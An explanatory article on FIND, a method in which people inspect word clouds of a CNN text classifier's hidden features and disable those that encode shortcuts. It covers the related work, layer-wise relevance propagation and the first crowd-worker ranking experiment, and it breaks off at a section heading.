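# Switching off hidden features of text classifiers after human inspection

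## How text classifiers use hidden features, and how people corrected classifiers before 2020

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a review "positive" or "negative", label a short biography "surgeon" or "nurse", or match a message to a newsgroup. Developers usually train a classifier by supplying texts with their correct classes, and an algorithm adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its answers mostly match. A neural classifier turns each text into a list of numbers, called hidden features, before it chooses a class. Some of these features respond to relevant parts of the text, such as words of praise in a review, while others respond to coincidental patterns in the training data.

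People can repair a trained text classifier by disabling some of its hidden features. They look at what each feature responds to and remove the influence of the irrelevant ones, usually by setting those features or their weights to zero. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni proposed this for small neural networks in *FIND* (2020), drawing on studies in which people corrected simpler classifiers word by word and on research into what the parts of a neural text classifier detect.

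### The two parts of a classifier

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues divide a neural text classifier into a feature extractor and an output layer. The extractor reads a text and produces a vector f = (f₁, f₂, …, f_d), where each of the d numbers is one hidden feature. The output layer turns that vector into a probability for each class:

p = softmax(Wf + b)

Here p is the list of class probabilities, which add up to one. W is a table of weights with a row for each class and a column for each hidden feature, and b holds one constant per class. The model computes a class's score by multiplying each feature by that class's weight for it, then adding up the products and the class's constant. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and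 0.12.

The output layer therefore does simple arithmetic that a person can follow one feature at a time. For example, if a hidden feature has the value 4 for some biography, with a weight of 0.5 for "nurse" and −0.25 for "surgeon", it adds 2 to the nurse score and subtracts 1 from the surgeon score. Setting the feature's column in W to zero removes both contributions and leaves every other term in the sums unchanged.

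Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) use the same property in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* to give each feature a "class identity", the class for which it has the largest weight. They add that a feature's contribution is much harder to establish when the final layers are not linear. Even with a linear output layer, the weights show only which class a feature supports. To find out what in the text gives the feature a high value, one must examine the extractor.

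### Convolutional filters and max-pooling

The 2020 work concentrated on one type of classifier, the convolutional neural network (CNN), whose extractor works in three steps. It first replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. It then passes a set of filters over the text. Each filter is a block of learned weights that covers a fixed number of consecutive words, called an n-gram. At each position, the network multiplies the numbers in the embeddings by the filter's weights and sums the products to get a score. Finally, the network keeps only each filter's highest score in the text, a step called max-pooling.

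A filter three words wide covers the sentence "This lamp is extremely useful" in three positions: "This lamp is", "lamp is extremely" and "is extremely useful". Jacovi and colleagues published word-by-word scores for one such filter, from a classifier of electronics reviews. It gave "is extremely useful" a score of 9.5, the sum of 2.3 for "is", 3.24 for "extremely" and 3.96 for "useful". If the other two positions scored 0.7 and 1.2, for example, max-pooling would keep 9.5 as the hidden feature and discard the rest. If the highest score were negative, a further function, the ReLU, would replace it with zero.

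Max-pooling also discards position and repetition, so a second "extremely useful" later in the review would add nothing to this feature. But a person can trace any positive feature value back to the n-gram that produced it, and a network with ten filters uses at most ten n-grams from a text of any length. Goldberg (2015), in *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing*, described the ideal case, in which each number in the pooled vector specialises in one sort of evidence and max-pooling picks out the strongest instance of it.

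Some n-grams survive by default, because max-pooling returns a filter's highest score even when nothing in the text triggers a strong response. Jacovi and colleagues looked for a threshold below which a filter's values carry no information. For each filter, they found the lowest value above which the classifier's prediction matched the filter's class at least 75% of the time, and they set everything below it to zero. On a classifier of film reviews, this removed roughly 44% of the pooled values, and performance rose slightly. For one filter, the threshold removed 99.99% of the values, which in effect disabled an entire hidden feature without reducing performance. A statistical rule selected that feature, without human inspection.

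### Shortcuts, and how to measure the damage

A shortcut is a pattern that goes with a class in the training data but is no reason for that class. 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages on different topics, is a common source of examples. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) explain in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* that some punctuation marks occur more often in one newsgroup because of the writing habits of the people who posted there. A classifier can use these marks to predict the topic, but they are unrelated to it and fail as clues in texts by other writers.

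Training alone gives little protection against this. The algorithm learns only from texts and labels, so it can use a punctuation habit that predicts the label just as it would use a relevant word. An ordinary test also misses the problem if the test messages come from the same newsgroups, because the same people wrote them. Researchers therefore also run out-of-distribution tests, which use texts from a different source than the training texts. A human reader who knows the topic can also see that a comma is not evidence for it.

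The usual measure of performance in this work is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores of all the classes, which counts a small class as much as a large one. Precision is the share of the texts assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall is the share of the class's texts that the classifier found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either is low. Suppose 90 texts belong to class A and 10 to class B, and a classifier assigns every text to A. It is right 90% of the time, but its F1 is 0.95 for class A and 0 for class B, so its macro F1 is about 0.47.

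### Correcting classifiers word by word

The first classifiers that people corrected through explanations were simpler than neural networks. Most used a "bag of words", a record of which words a text contains that ignores their order. A Naive Bayes classifier combines estimates of how common each word is in each class. A support vector machine (SVM) finds a boundary between the classes in the space of word counts. Both classifiers' input features are words, which people can read and judge.

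In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) objected that users could do little more than mark a prediction right or wrong. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, Stumpf's team studied the kinds of feedback people give when they see a prediction with an explanation, and used some of it, such as lists of important words for each category, to improve the classifier. In a related experiment on early training, when data are scarce, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues found that keywords from users raised accuracy. They also found that the classifier's behaviour was unstable at first, often with large swings.

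Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, gave users direct control over the weights. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, describe the prototype, EluciDebug, which sorted email with a Naive Bayes classifier. It showed users which words separated work messages from personal ones and how much each word mattered. Users could add a word the classifier didn't use, or change the importance of one it did. In the evaluation by Kulesza and colleagues, EluciDebug raised participants' understanding of the system by 52%, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a conventional system.

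That kind of editing depends on a classifier with a readable weight for each word. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which estimates how much each word in a text contributed to one prediction without access to the classifier's parameters. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe how Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to repair an SVM trained on 20 Newsgroups. Crowdworkers looked at LIME explanations for ten predictions and marked words that should not have mattered. The researchers then deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. It did better on new texts after each of three rounds.

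Teso and Kersting (2019) built a similar loop, CAIPI, which selects an unlabelled text, predicts its class and explains the prediction with LIME. The user removes irrelevant words from the explanation, and CAIPI generates more training texts from the correction and retrains the classifier. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list CAIPI's text experiment as a simulation with a logistic regression classifier, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what real users would do.

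A user who corrects one explanation at a time can only object to shortcuts that appear in the chosen examples, and checking the explanation of every training text would take a lot of work. In a neural classifier, a word also has no single weight that the user could turn down, because its effect on the hidden features depends on the words around it and on every filter that covers it. Retraining on edited texts may remove a shortcut, but it does not show the user which parts of the classifier relied on it.

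### Local decision pitfalls

Sensible-looking corrections do not reliably help, even on simple classifiers. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) tested this in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* with 25 people who had taken machine learning courses or built models. Each participant received a classifier of film reviews, a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote), trained on 400 reviews. It began with about 6,460 features, each a single word or a run of two or three words. The participant judged the 56 most informative words one at a time. For each word, the screen showed ten snippets from reviews and the classifier's F1 score with and without the word, measured on a development set of 100 reviews. If the participant called the word irrelevant, the system deleted it and retrained the classifier before showing the next word.

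Participants removed 28.3 of the 56 words on average. The average F1 on the development set, the score they could see, rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 test reviews that they could not see, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. The participants had partly fitted the classifier to the quirks of 100 reviews, so a visible gain can fail to carry over to new texts. However, the fall on the test set was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.230), so the experiment does not establish that participants made the classifiers worse on average. Some participants improved theirs.

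When Wu and colleagues modelled the participants' decisions, the emotional charge of a word had about three times as much weight as the reported change in F1. Participants kept words like "awful" because they knew what the words meant, and they said afterwards that they had cared little about the score. They could not tell from either a word's meaning or the change in F1 how the word interacted with the thousands of other features still in the classifier. Even among those who ended with a better classifier, the test score rose and fell along the way.

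To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Wu and colleagues ran 97,200 simulations with artificial users, using three types of classifier on film reviews, tweets and spam email. Editing the features helped on average when the training and development data totalled 500 texts, had no significant effect with 1,000, and did harm with 5,000. Averaged over the other conditions, editing led to a small gain on film reviews and losses on tweets and spam email.

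In one of the simulated strategies, the artificial user corrected single predictions. It took the most badly misclassified text, deleted or replaced features until the label was right, and then went on to the next text. Wu and colleagues had expected this strategy to do the most damage, but its average effect did not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.757), and neither did those of the other two strategies. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cite the study as evidence that local improvements to individual predictions can add up to worse overall performance. In some simulations, locally sensible changes did lower the test score, mainly with larger training sets. However, the human participants judged words rather than whole predictions, and in the simulations correcting whole predictions was no worse than deleting words.

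As a remedy, Wu and colleagues suggested giving users a fuller picture of the model before asking them to change it, and asking for judgements at a higher level than single words. Hidden features are one candidate for users to judge instead of words, if a person can tell what the features respond to.

### One filter, several patterns

Jacovi and colleagues had examined that question for CNNs a year earlier, using sentiment classifiers for film, electronics and business reviews. The common view was that each filter detects one family of closely related n-grams, such as "had no issues" and "had no problems". If so, a list of a filter's highest-scoring n-grams would be enough to describe it.

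The n-grams used to describe a filter have to come from real texts. Each word position in a filter has its own weights, so one can search the vocabulary for the words that would score highest in each position. For one filter in the electronics classifier, these are "saves", "delight" and "invaluable", with a combined score of 9.0, but nobody writes that phrase. The highest-scoring n-gram in real reviews was "still working perfect", at 6.42. Across all filters, the best real n-grams scored about 30% below the best possible ones. A word can have a high weight by chance, which does no harm if the word rarely appears with other high-scoring words. A description built from the weights alone would therefore mislead.

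Then they took all the n-grams above a filter's threshold and grouped them by how the score was spread over the word positions. For one filter, in a classifier of Yelp business reviews, the n-grams fell into two groups. The larger group, with 83% of the n-grams, contained phrases such as "was super intriguing" and "also well worth", in which most of the score came from the last two words. The other 17% began with phrases like "go wrong". The filter links these to the positive class because Yelp reviewers nearly always write that you "can't go wrong", and the three-word window often leaves out the "can't". On reviews from a source where "go wrong" usually describes a real problem, the same filter would push towards the wrong class.

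Filters also suppress n-grams. Jacovi and colleagues searched for low-scoring n-grams that differed by one word from high-scoring ones. The filter that gave "is extremely useful" 9.5 gave "is not useful" only 2.86, because "not" in the middle position contributed −3.4 and offset most of the score from "useful". "Is only useful" scored 3.44 for the same reason. The filter handles a simple form of negation, but a list of its top n-grams does not show this, because low-scoring n-grams rarely survive max-pooling. Jacovi and colleagues proposed describing each filter more fully by listing the class it supports, its threshold, its groups of n-grams and the similar n-grams it suppresses. They did not ask anyone to use these descriptions to change a classifier.

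Together with the results on word-level editing, this made hidden features attractive targets for human feedback. A filter collects n-grams from the whole training set, so a person judging it sees evidence from many texts at once. A small CNN also has only a few dozen filters, whereas the random forest had thousands of words. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues argued that such feedback helps to avoid local decision pitfalls. Their study is the only one of the fifteen in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey in which people gave feedback on learned features. Their argument is plausible but incomplete, because deleting a word from a random forest also changes its behaviour on every text, and the participants still could not foresee the result. Someone who judges filters one by one has a better view of each but may still not know how they work together.

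The finding that one filter can respond to several patterns is also a problem for the whole approach. A mixed feature, which is a hidden feature that responds both to relevant patterns and to shortcuts, has a single value and a single column of weights in the output layer, so disabling it removes everything it detects. If a filter responds both to "atheists" and to the name of a frequent poster, keeping it preserves the shortcut and disabling it discards real evidence about the topic. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, citing Jacovi's result, and suggest combining the method with training techniques that separate the patterns into different features.

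## The FIND method: a word cloud and a switch for each feature

FIND (Feature Investigation aNd Disabling) addresses problems that developers discover only after training. A developer who expects a gender bias can prepare for it, for example by adding copies of the training texts with the genders swapped. FIND doesn't require developers to anticipate the problem, because a person looks through the trained classifier's hidden features for anything that should not affect the decision. The method needs only the classifier and its training data.

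Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues assume that each hidden feature captures a pattern in the text that is useful for classification. If people can see the pattern, they can judge whether it is relevant to the task and whether the output layer associates it with the right class. FIND shows them the pattern as a word cloud of the n-grams that activate the feature. If they judge the feature to be irrelevant or associated with the wrong class, FIND disables it and then retrains the output layer on the remaining features.

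### The classifiers

The study used the same small CNN design for every task. It had ten filters each for spans of two, three and four words, so the extractor turned each text into 30 hidden features. The researchers trimmed or padded every text to 150 words. They used embeddings from GloVe, a published set of word vectors with 300 numbers per word, and kept them fixed during training.

Training therefore changed only the filters, which had 27,030 parameters, and the output layer, which had 62 in a two-class task (30 weights and one constant for each class). The training sets were also small, from 100 to about 10,000 texts.

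For each task, the researchers trained three classifiers with different random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Each classifier learned different filters, so people had to judge 30 new word clouds for each one. The published results are averages over the three classifiers.

### Tracing a feature back to words

FIND uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to find out which words gave a feature its value. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to show which pixels led an image classifier to its answer. LRP takes one number the network has computed and passes it backwards through the layers to the inputs. At each step, a neuron (a unit that adds up weighted inputs) divides its share of that number, called its relevance,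 among the neurons that fed into it.

Suppose neuron k has n inputs. Input j has the value x_j and the weight w_jk, and the neuron adds a constant b_k. LRP first works out how much input j contributed, with an equal share of the constant:

z_jk = x_j w_jk + b_k / n

If the neuron's relevance is R_k, the version of LRP in FIND, called LRP-ε, passes this much of it to input j:

R_j←k = z_jk / (ε + Σ z_j′k) × R_k

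The sum runs over all n inputs, and ε is a small positive number, 10⁻⁷ in FIND. When an input feeds several neurons, LRP adds up the relevance it receives from each of them.

For example, a neuron might have inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 1.5 and −1, and a constant of zero. The inputs contribute 3 and −1, so the neuron's value is 2. If LRP starts from that value and ε is small enough to ignore, the first input receives 3/2 × 2 = 3 and the second receives −1/2 × 2 = −1. The two amounts add up to 2, and the minus sign shows that the second input lowered the neuron's value.

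Bach and colleagues require the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer, but they point out that this alone does not make an explanation meaningful. A different rule could divide the relevance in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. In the example, the inputs would then receive 1.5 and 0.5, which also add up to 2, but the second input would appear to have supported the neuron.

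The term ε prevents division by a number close to zero. If the contributions were 3 and −2.99, their sum would be 0.01, and a relevance of 1 from the layer above would split into 300 and −299. Setting ε to 0.01 would halve these amounts to 150 and −149.5, but their total would be 0.5, so half of the relevance would be lost. With ε at 10⁻⁷, the loss is usually negligible.

The original rule subtracts ε when the sum is negative, so that the denominator always moves away from zero. The formula given by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues always adds ε. This makes no difference for their CNN features, because a feature with a positive value after the ReLU must have had a positive sum.

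In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) were the first to apply LRP to text. They explained the predictions of a CNN that sorted 20 Newsgroups messages into twenty topics. They scored each word by adding up the relevance of all the numbers in its embedding. At the max-pooling step, they passed all the relevance to the position with the highest value, since max-pooling had discarded the others.

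They checked the scores by deleting words. When they deleted the most relevant words first from messages that the CNN had classified correctly, accuracy fell faster than when they deleted words at random or used sensitivity analysis, which scores a word by how strongly a small change to its embedding would alter the output. When they deleted the words with the lowest relevance for the true topic from misclassified messages, accuracy rose. So in this CNN, words with positive scores supported the topic, and words with negative scores counted against it.

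That test concerned the classifier's final output, while FIND starts from a hidden feature. This shortens the calculation for a CNN, because only one layer of weights lies between the feature and the embeddings. In the earlier example, a filter gave "is extremely useful" a score of 9.5. LRP passes the whole 9.5 back through max-pooling to that phrase and, leaving aside the filter's constant, divides it into the three word scores that Jacovi and colleagues published. Every other word in the review gets zero.

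Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that cropping the text to the words with non-zero relevance leaves the n-gram that max-pooling selected. For CNNs, a program could therefore skip LRP and record the selected n-gram. LRP becomes necessary in networks where a feature can depend on words anywhere in the text.

### Drawing the word cloud

FIND repeats this for every feature and every training text. One training set contained 3,832 short biographies of surgeons and nurses, so for a classifier with 30 features, FIND had to trace 114,960 feature values. Each text supplies at most one n-gram to a feature's cloud, and none if the feature is zero for that text.

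An n-gram's font size corresponds to the value it gives the feature. One cloud in the study came from a filter two words wide and contained phrases such as "love love", "love my" and "loves his". A reader can quickly see that this filter responds to expressions of affection, which would take much longer to work out from its 600 weights.

The cloud is still a partial description. It shows whole n-grams without the scores of their individual words, so a viewer can't tell whether "love" or "my" contributed more to the filter's response. It also leaves out the n-grams that the filter suppresses. Because it covers only the training texts, it can't show how the filter would respond to phrases that don't appear in them.

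Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also warn that word clouds can reveal sensitive content, because they display phrases from the training data. This would matter, for example, if developers wanted to send word clouds from a classifier of medical notes to outside workers.

### Asking people which class the cloud suits

The researchers recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers looked at a word cloud and chose the class it was relevant to, so they did not need to know what a hidden feature was. For the biographies, the options were "surgeon", "nurse" and "it could be either".

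Ten workers answered each question, giving 300 answers for a classifier with 30 features. In the two experiments that used FIND to repair classifiers, a majority vote decided the answer for each cloud. A preliminary experiment instead used average scores to rank the features by quality.

FIND then compares the workers' answer with the class that the feature supports in the classifier, which is the class with the larger weight in W. The signs of the weights often identify this class, since one is usually positive and the other negative, but both can be positive. One feature in a classifier of restaurant reviews had a weight of 0.209 for the positive class and 0.385 for the negative class. It raised both scores, but it supported the negative class because it raised that score more, and with two classes the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores.

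FIND keeps a feature if the majority of workers pick the class it supports, and disables it otherwise. Suppose six workers choose "nurse" for a feature's word cloud, three choose "it could be either" and one chooses "surgeon". FIND keeps the feature if its larger weight is for nurse and disables it if the larger weight is for surgeon.

A feature can fail in two ways. Its pattern may be irrelevant to the task, as the "love" cloud would be in a classifier that sorts products into categories. Or the pattern may be relevant but count towards the wrong class, as the same cloud would if it supported the negative class in a sentiment classifier. In both cases, FIND only lets a person keep the feature or disable it. But in the second case the filter has found good evidence and only the weights are wrong, so a person could keep that evidence if they were able to reverse the weights, much as EluciDebug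 let its users change the importance of a word.

### The mask

To disable features, FIND adds a second table of numbers, the mask Q, to the formula for the output layer:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

The mask Q has the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by the entry in the same position in Q. At first every entry in Q is one, so the classifier behaves as before. To disable a feature, FIND sets its column in Q to zero. Because Q has an entry for each pair of class and feature, it could disconnect a feature from one class and leave it connected to another, but FIND always sets the whole column to zero.

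An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a classifier of surgeons and nurses has three hidden features, which respond to "surgery", "she" and "nursing". A female surgeon's biography gives them the values 0.9, 1.5 and 0.3. The weights for surgeon are 1.2, −0.9 and −1.1, the weights for nurse are the same numbers with opposite signs, and the constants are zero. The surgeon score is:

0.9 × 1.2 + 1.5 × (−0.9) + 0.3 × (−1.1) = 1.08 − 1.35 − 0.33 = −0.60

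The nurse score is 0.60, and softmax turns the two scores into a probability of 0.77 for nurse. The classifier is wrong, mainly because "she" lowered the surgeon score by 1.35. The table shows what happens when a person disables one feature, before any retraining.

| Disabled feature | Surgeon score | Nurse score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.60 | 0.60 | Nurse, 0.77 |
| "she" | 0.75 | −0.75 | Surgeon, 0.82 |
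| "surgery" | −1.68 | 1.68 | Nurse, 0.97 |

Disabling "she" corrects the prediction, but disabling "surgery" by mistake makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer, because it removes the only evidence for surgeon and leaves the "she" shortcut in place. The benefit therefore depends on whether people choose the right feature.

Disabling a shortcut also affects texts that the classifier already gets right. Suppose a female nurse's biography has the values 0.1, 1.5 and 1.2 for the same three features. The classifier gives nurse a probability of 0.99 with all three enabled and 0.92 with the "she" feature disabled. It still answers correctly, but with less evidence.

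### Retraining the output layer

After disabling features, FIND freezes the extractor, keeps the mask fixed, and retrains the output layer on the original training data. The old weights were learned with all 30 features available, so they may not suit the smaller set. In the example, the "nursing" feature could take a larger weight now that the "she" feature is disabled. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni explain on their code page that the classifier needs this step to make full use of the remaining features.

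Because the extractor is frozen, each filter still responds to the n-grams that people saw in its word cloud. If training could also change the filters, a filter that people had approved might learn to detect "she", and someone would have to inspect all the clouds again.

The step also adjusts few parameters, at most 62 in a task with two classes. If people have disabled ten features, only 42 of those parameters still affect the output.

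### What disabling guarantees

A disabled feature has no direct influence on the prediction because the output layer multiplies its value by zero for every class. Retraining cannot reverse this, since any new weight would also be multiplied by zero.

But the guarantee applies only to the disabled feature. Several filters can learn the same shortcut, especially when it is common in the training data. If one filter responds to "she" and another to "her", the classifier can still use gender after someone disables the first.

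Retraining can even make that second filter more important. In the basic form of this training, each text changes the weight between feature i and class c in proportion to

(y_c − p_c) × f_i

where y_c is 1 if the text belongs to class c and 0 if it does not, p_c is the probability that the classifier gives to that class, and f_i is the value of the feature. For a disabled feature the mask multiplies this by zero as well, so its weights stay where they are.

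Each nurse's biography that contains "her" pushes up the nurse weight of the "her" feature, and the push is larger when the classifier gives nurse a low probability. Each surgeon's biography that contains "her" pushes the weight down, and the push is larger when the classifier gives nurse a high probability. If the original training ran until the weights settled, these pushes balanced out.

Disabling "she" lowers the probability of nurse in biographies that contain "she", many of which also contain "her". When retraining starts, the nurses' biographies therefore raise the nurse weight of "her" more strongly, while the surgeons' biographies lower it less. The two effects no longer cancel, so the weight rises. The classifier begins to replace one gender word with another because doing so still improves its fit to the training data.

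For example, suppose the surgeon's biography also gives the "her" feature a value of 1, and that this feature's weights are −0.25 for surgeon and 0.25 for nurse. With "she" disabled, the surgeon score is 0.50, and the classifier correctly predicts surgeon with a probability of 0.73. If retraining then changed the weights of "her" to −0.9 and 0.9 and left the others unchanged, the surgeon score would fall to −0.15, and the classifier would again predict nurse, with a probability of 0.57.

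How much this happens depends on the data and the other features. The weight of "nursing" would rise too, and if that feature explained the nurses' biographies well enough, the weight of "her" would rise little. If the workers disabled every feature that detected gender, there would be none left for retraining to strengthen. A user of FIND therefore has to inspect all the features and then test whether the shortcut is gone, for example by comparing the classifier's errors on men and women.

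### Two word clouds for BiLSTM networks

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also adapted FIND to another extractor, the bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM). An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each word. A BiLSTM combines one LSTM that reads from the beginning with another that reads from the end. In this study, each direction had 15 units, and the extractor kept each unit's highest value across the text, which again gave 30 hidden features.

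The extractor picks out one position for each feature, but the value there can depend on every word the network has read so far. LRP has to divide the value among all those words, because there is no window of two, three or four words to cut out and display.

An LSTM also multiplies pairs of numbers, which the LRP-ε rule does not cover. One number in each pair is a gate, a value between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the other number, the signal, to keep. LRP therefore needs a way to divide the relevance of the product between them. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving all of it to the signal. If a gate of 0.2 reduces a signal of 5 to 1, for example, the signal receives all the relevance of that 1. The gate still affects the explanation, because a smaller product receives less relevance from the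 layers above.

Later tests supported this choice. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained small LSTMs to add two numbers from a longer sequence, a task whose correct explanation is known. When the signal received all the relevance, the scores correlated perfectly with the two numbers, and the rest of the sequence received almost no relevance. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) also reports that this rule gave the most pertinent results of those tested on standard LSTMs.

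Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues adapted the 2017 code to trace hidden features instead of predictions. They drew two word clouds for each feature. One contains the three words from each training text that raised the feature's value most (positive relevance), and the other contains the three that lowered it most (negative relevance).

Workers judged the two clouds separately. For a feature that supports the positive class in a sentiment classifier, the cloud of words that raise it should look positive, and the cloud of words that lower it should look negative. The feature's score was the sum of its scores for the two clouds.

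The BiLSTM clouds are less reliable than the CNN clouds. When the researchers disabled BiLSTM features according to the workers' scores, performance did not change in the expected order, and they suspected that the clouds did not describe the features accurately. One possible reason is that the clouds show single words without context. Arras and colleagues found that, in film reviews, the relevance of "not" depended on what came next. It had positive relevance for the class "very negative" before words like "good" and "funny", and negative relevance before "horrible". A word like this could appear in both clouds of a feature, and the viewer would not see the phrases that explain why.

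Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggested replacing tanh, the usual output function in LSTMs, with ReLU. Unlike tanh, ReLU never produces negative values, so one word cloud might then be enough for each feature. They did not report testing this, and their public code supports only CNNs. Lertvittayakumjorn's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Explainable NLP for Human-AI Collaboration*, describes the framework as one for debugging "simple deep text classifiers".

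## What is lost when useful features are disabled: FIND's first experiment

FIND only works if people can tell useful features from poor ones by looking at word clouds. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested this before they tried to repair any classifier. They asked crowd workers to judge every feature in a set of deliberately weak classifiers, sorted the features by score, and disabled them in groups of ten. If the workers could judge features from the word clouds, disabling the highest-scoring ones should do the most damage. The experiment therefore also measured what a classifier loses when someone disables good features by mistake.

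In one task, CNNs classified Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative after training on 500 reviews. In the other, CNNs sorted Amazon product reviews into four categories (clothing, shoes and jewellery; digital music; office products; toys and games) after training on 100. The researchers chose small training sets so that the features would vary in quality. Some filters would detect useful phrases, while others would fit patterns that occurred by chance in the few training reviews. The test sets contained 38,000 Yelp reviews and 20,000 Amazon reviews.

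### Scoring and ranking the features

Ten workers rated each Yelp word cloud on a five-point scale from positive to negative. If the feature supported the negative class in the classifier, "mostly negative" scored 2 points, "partially negative" 1, "neither" 0, "partially positive" −1 and "mostly positive" −2. The scale was reversed for features that supported the positive class. Each feature's score was the average of the ten workers' points.

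One feature scored 2.0 because all ten workers chose the strongest answer that agreed with the classifier. Another, whose cloud contained the word "delicious", scored 1.2. A third scored −0.7 because some workers thought its cloud was positive, while the classifier used the feature as evidence for the negative class. A score near zero can mean that the cloud conveyed no sentiment, but a clearly negative score means that people saw a sentiment in the cloud and the classifier used the feature as evidence for the opposite one.

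The same scale would have needed nine options for the four Amazon categories, which the researchers considered too many, so workers chose one category or "none". The researchers rescaled each feature's four weights so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. An answer's score was the rescaled weight of the chosen category, and "none" always scored 0. For example, weights of 0.5 for clothing, 0.1 for music, −0.3 for office products and 0.3 for toys would become 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.75.

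On this scale, guesses could raise the scores of poor features. If the cloud in the example were meaningless, a worker who answered "none" would give the feature 0, but one who guessed "toys" would give it 0.75.

For both tasks, the researchers sorted each classifier's 30 features by score and called the top ten rank A, the next ten rank B and the last ten rank C. The ranks are relative, so rank C could include features that most workers found sensible.

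### Results for the CNNs

The table gives the average macro F1 of three classifiers for each task, with the change from the original in brackets.

| Disabled ranks | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| A | 0.676 (−0.056) | 0.744 (−0.085) |
| B | 0.710 (−0.022) | 0.785 (−0.044) |
| C | 0.743 (+0.011) | 0.821 (−0.008) |
| A and B | 0.599 (−0.133) | 0.556 (−0.273) |
| A and C | 0.678 (−0.054) | 0.669 (−0.160) |
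| B and C | 0.705 (−0.027) | 0.754 (−0.075) |

On both tasks, disabling rank A did the most harm and disabling rank C the least. Each rank contains ten features, so the number of disabled features can't explain the difference. The last three rows, which give the scores with a single rank left, confirm this order. On Yelp, the classifiers scored 0.705 with only rank A, 0.678 with only B and 0.599 with only C. The corresponding Amazon scores were 0.754, 0.669 and 0.556.

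*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) applies a similar check to neurons ranked by a program. It keeps only the highest- or lowest-ranked neurons, sets the rest to zero and compares the accuracy. In FIND, people ranked the features. Their ranking agreed with the classifiers' performance on two different tasks, which is good evidence that a group of workers can judge CNN features from word clouds.

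The evidence that people can improve a classifier by disabling irrelevant features is much weaker. Disabling rank C raised the Yelp score by 0.011, which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues present as a sign of such improvement. But the scores of the three original classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.04, almost four times the gain. Most of this variation comes from the random seeds used in training, since with 38,000 test reviews, the choice of reviews would typically shift accuracy by only about 0.002.

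All three classifiers may still have improved by about 0.01, each from a different starting point. Checking this would require comparing each classifier with its own edited version, but the published figures are averages and standard deviations for each condition. On Amazon, disabling the rank C features lowered the score slightly, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues concluded that even these features contained some useful knowledge.

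The Yelp gain came entirely from the positive reviews. Their F1 rose from 0.666 to 0.730, while the F1 for negative reviews fell from 0.758 to 0.754. This may be because rank C contained several features like the one that scored −0.7, which pushed reviews with positive phrases towards the negative class. It could also be chance, since the class scores varied by 0.04 to 0.06 between runs.

### Two formulas called macro F1

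The published macro F1 scores are not the averages of the class F1 scores. With ranks A and B disabled, the Yelp classifiers had an F1 of 0.681 for negative reviews and 0.334 for positive ones. The average of these is 0.508, but the published macro F1 is 0.599, a gap that averaging over three runs can't produce.

The likely explanation is that researchers use the same name for two measures. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, distinguish the average of the class F1 scores from a formula that first averages precision (P) and recall (R) over the classes and then combines them:

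2 × average P × average R / (average P + average R)

Suppose a classifier sorts 50 negative and 50 positive reviews. It labels 47 of the negative reviews correctly but only 10 of the positive ones, because it calls most reviews negative. The F1 scores are 0.69 for the negative class and 0.32 for the positive class, which average 0.50. The average precision is 0.65 and the average recall is 0.57, so the other formula gives 0.61. These figures are close to those for the Yelp classifiers without ranks A and B.

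Opitz and Burst show that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first and can give one up to 0.5 higher. The second formula inflates the scores of classifiers that favour one class, and they recommend averaging the class scores instead. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) also finds the second formula harder to interpret, though many papers use it.

For FIND, the choice of score changes the size of the effects more than their order. With averaged class scores, disabling ranks A and B on Yelp lowers the result by about 0.20 instead of 0.13, and disabling rank C raises it by 0.03 instead of 0.01. Even the 0.03 gain is smaller than the variation between runs. The Amazon scores differ less because those classifiers' errors were spread more evenly.

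### Why the losses do not add up

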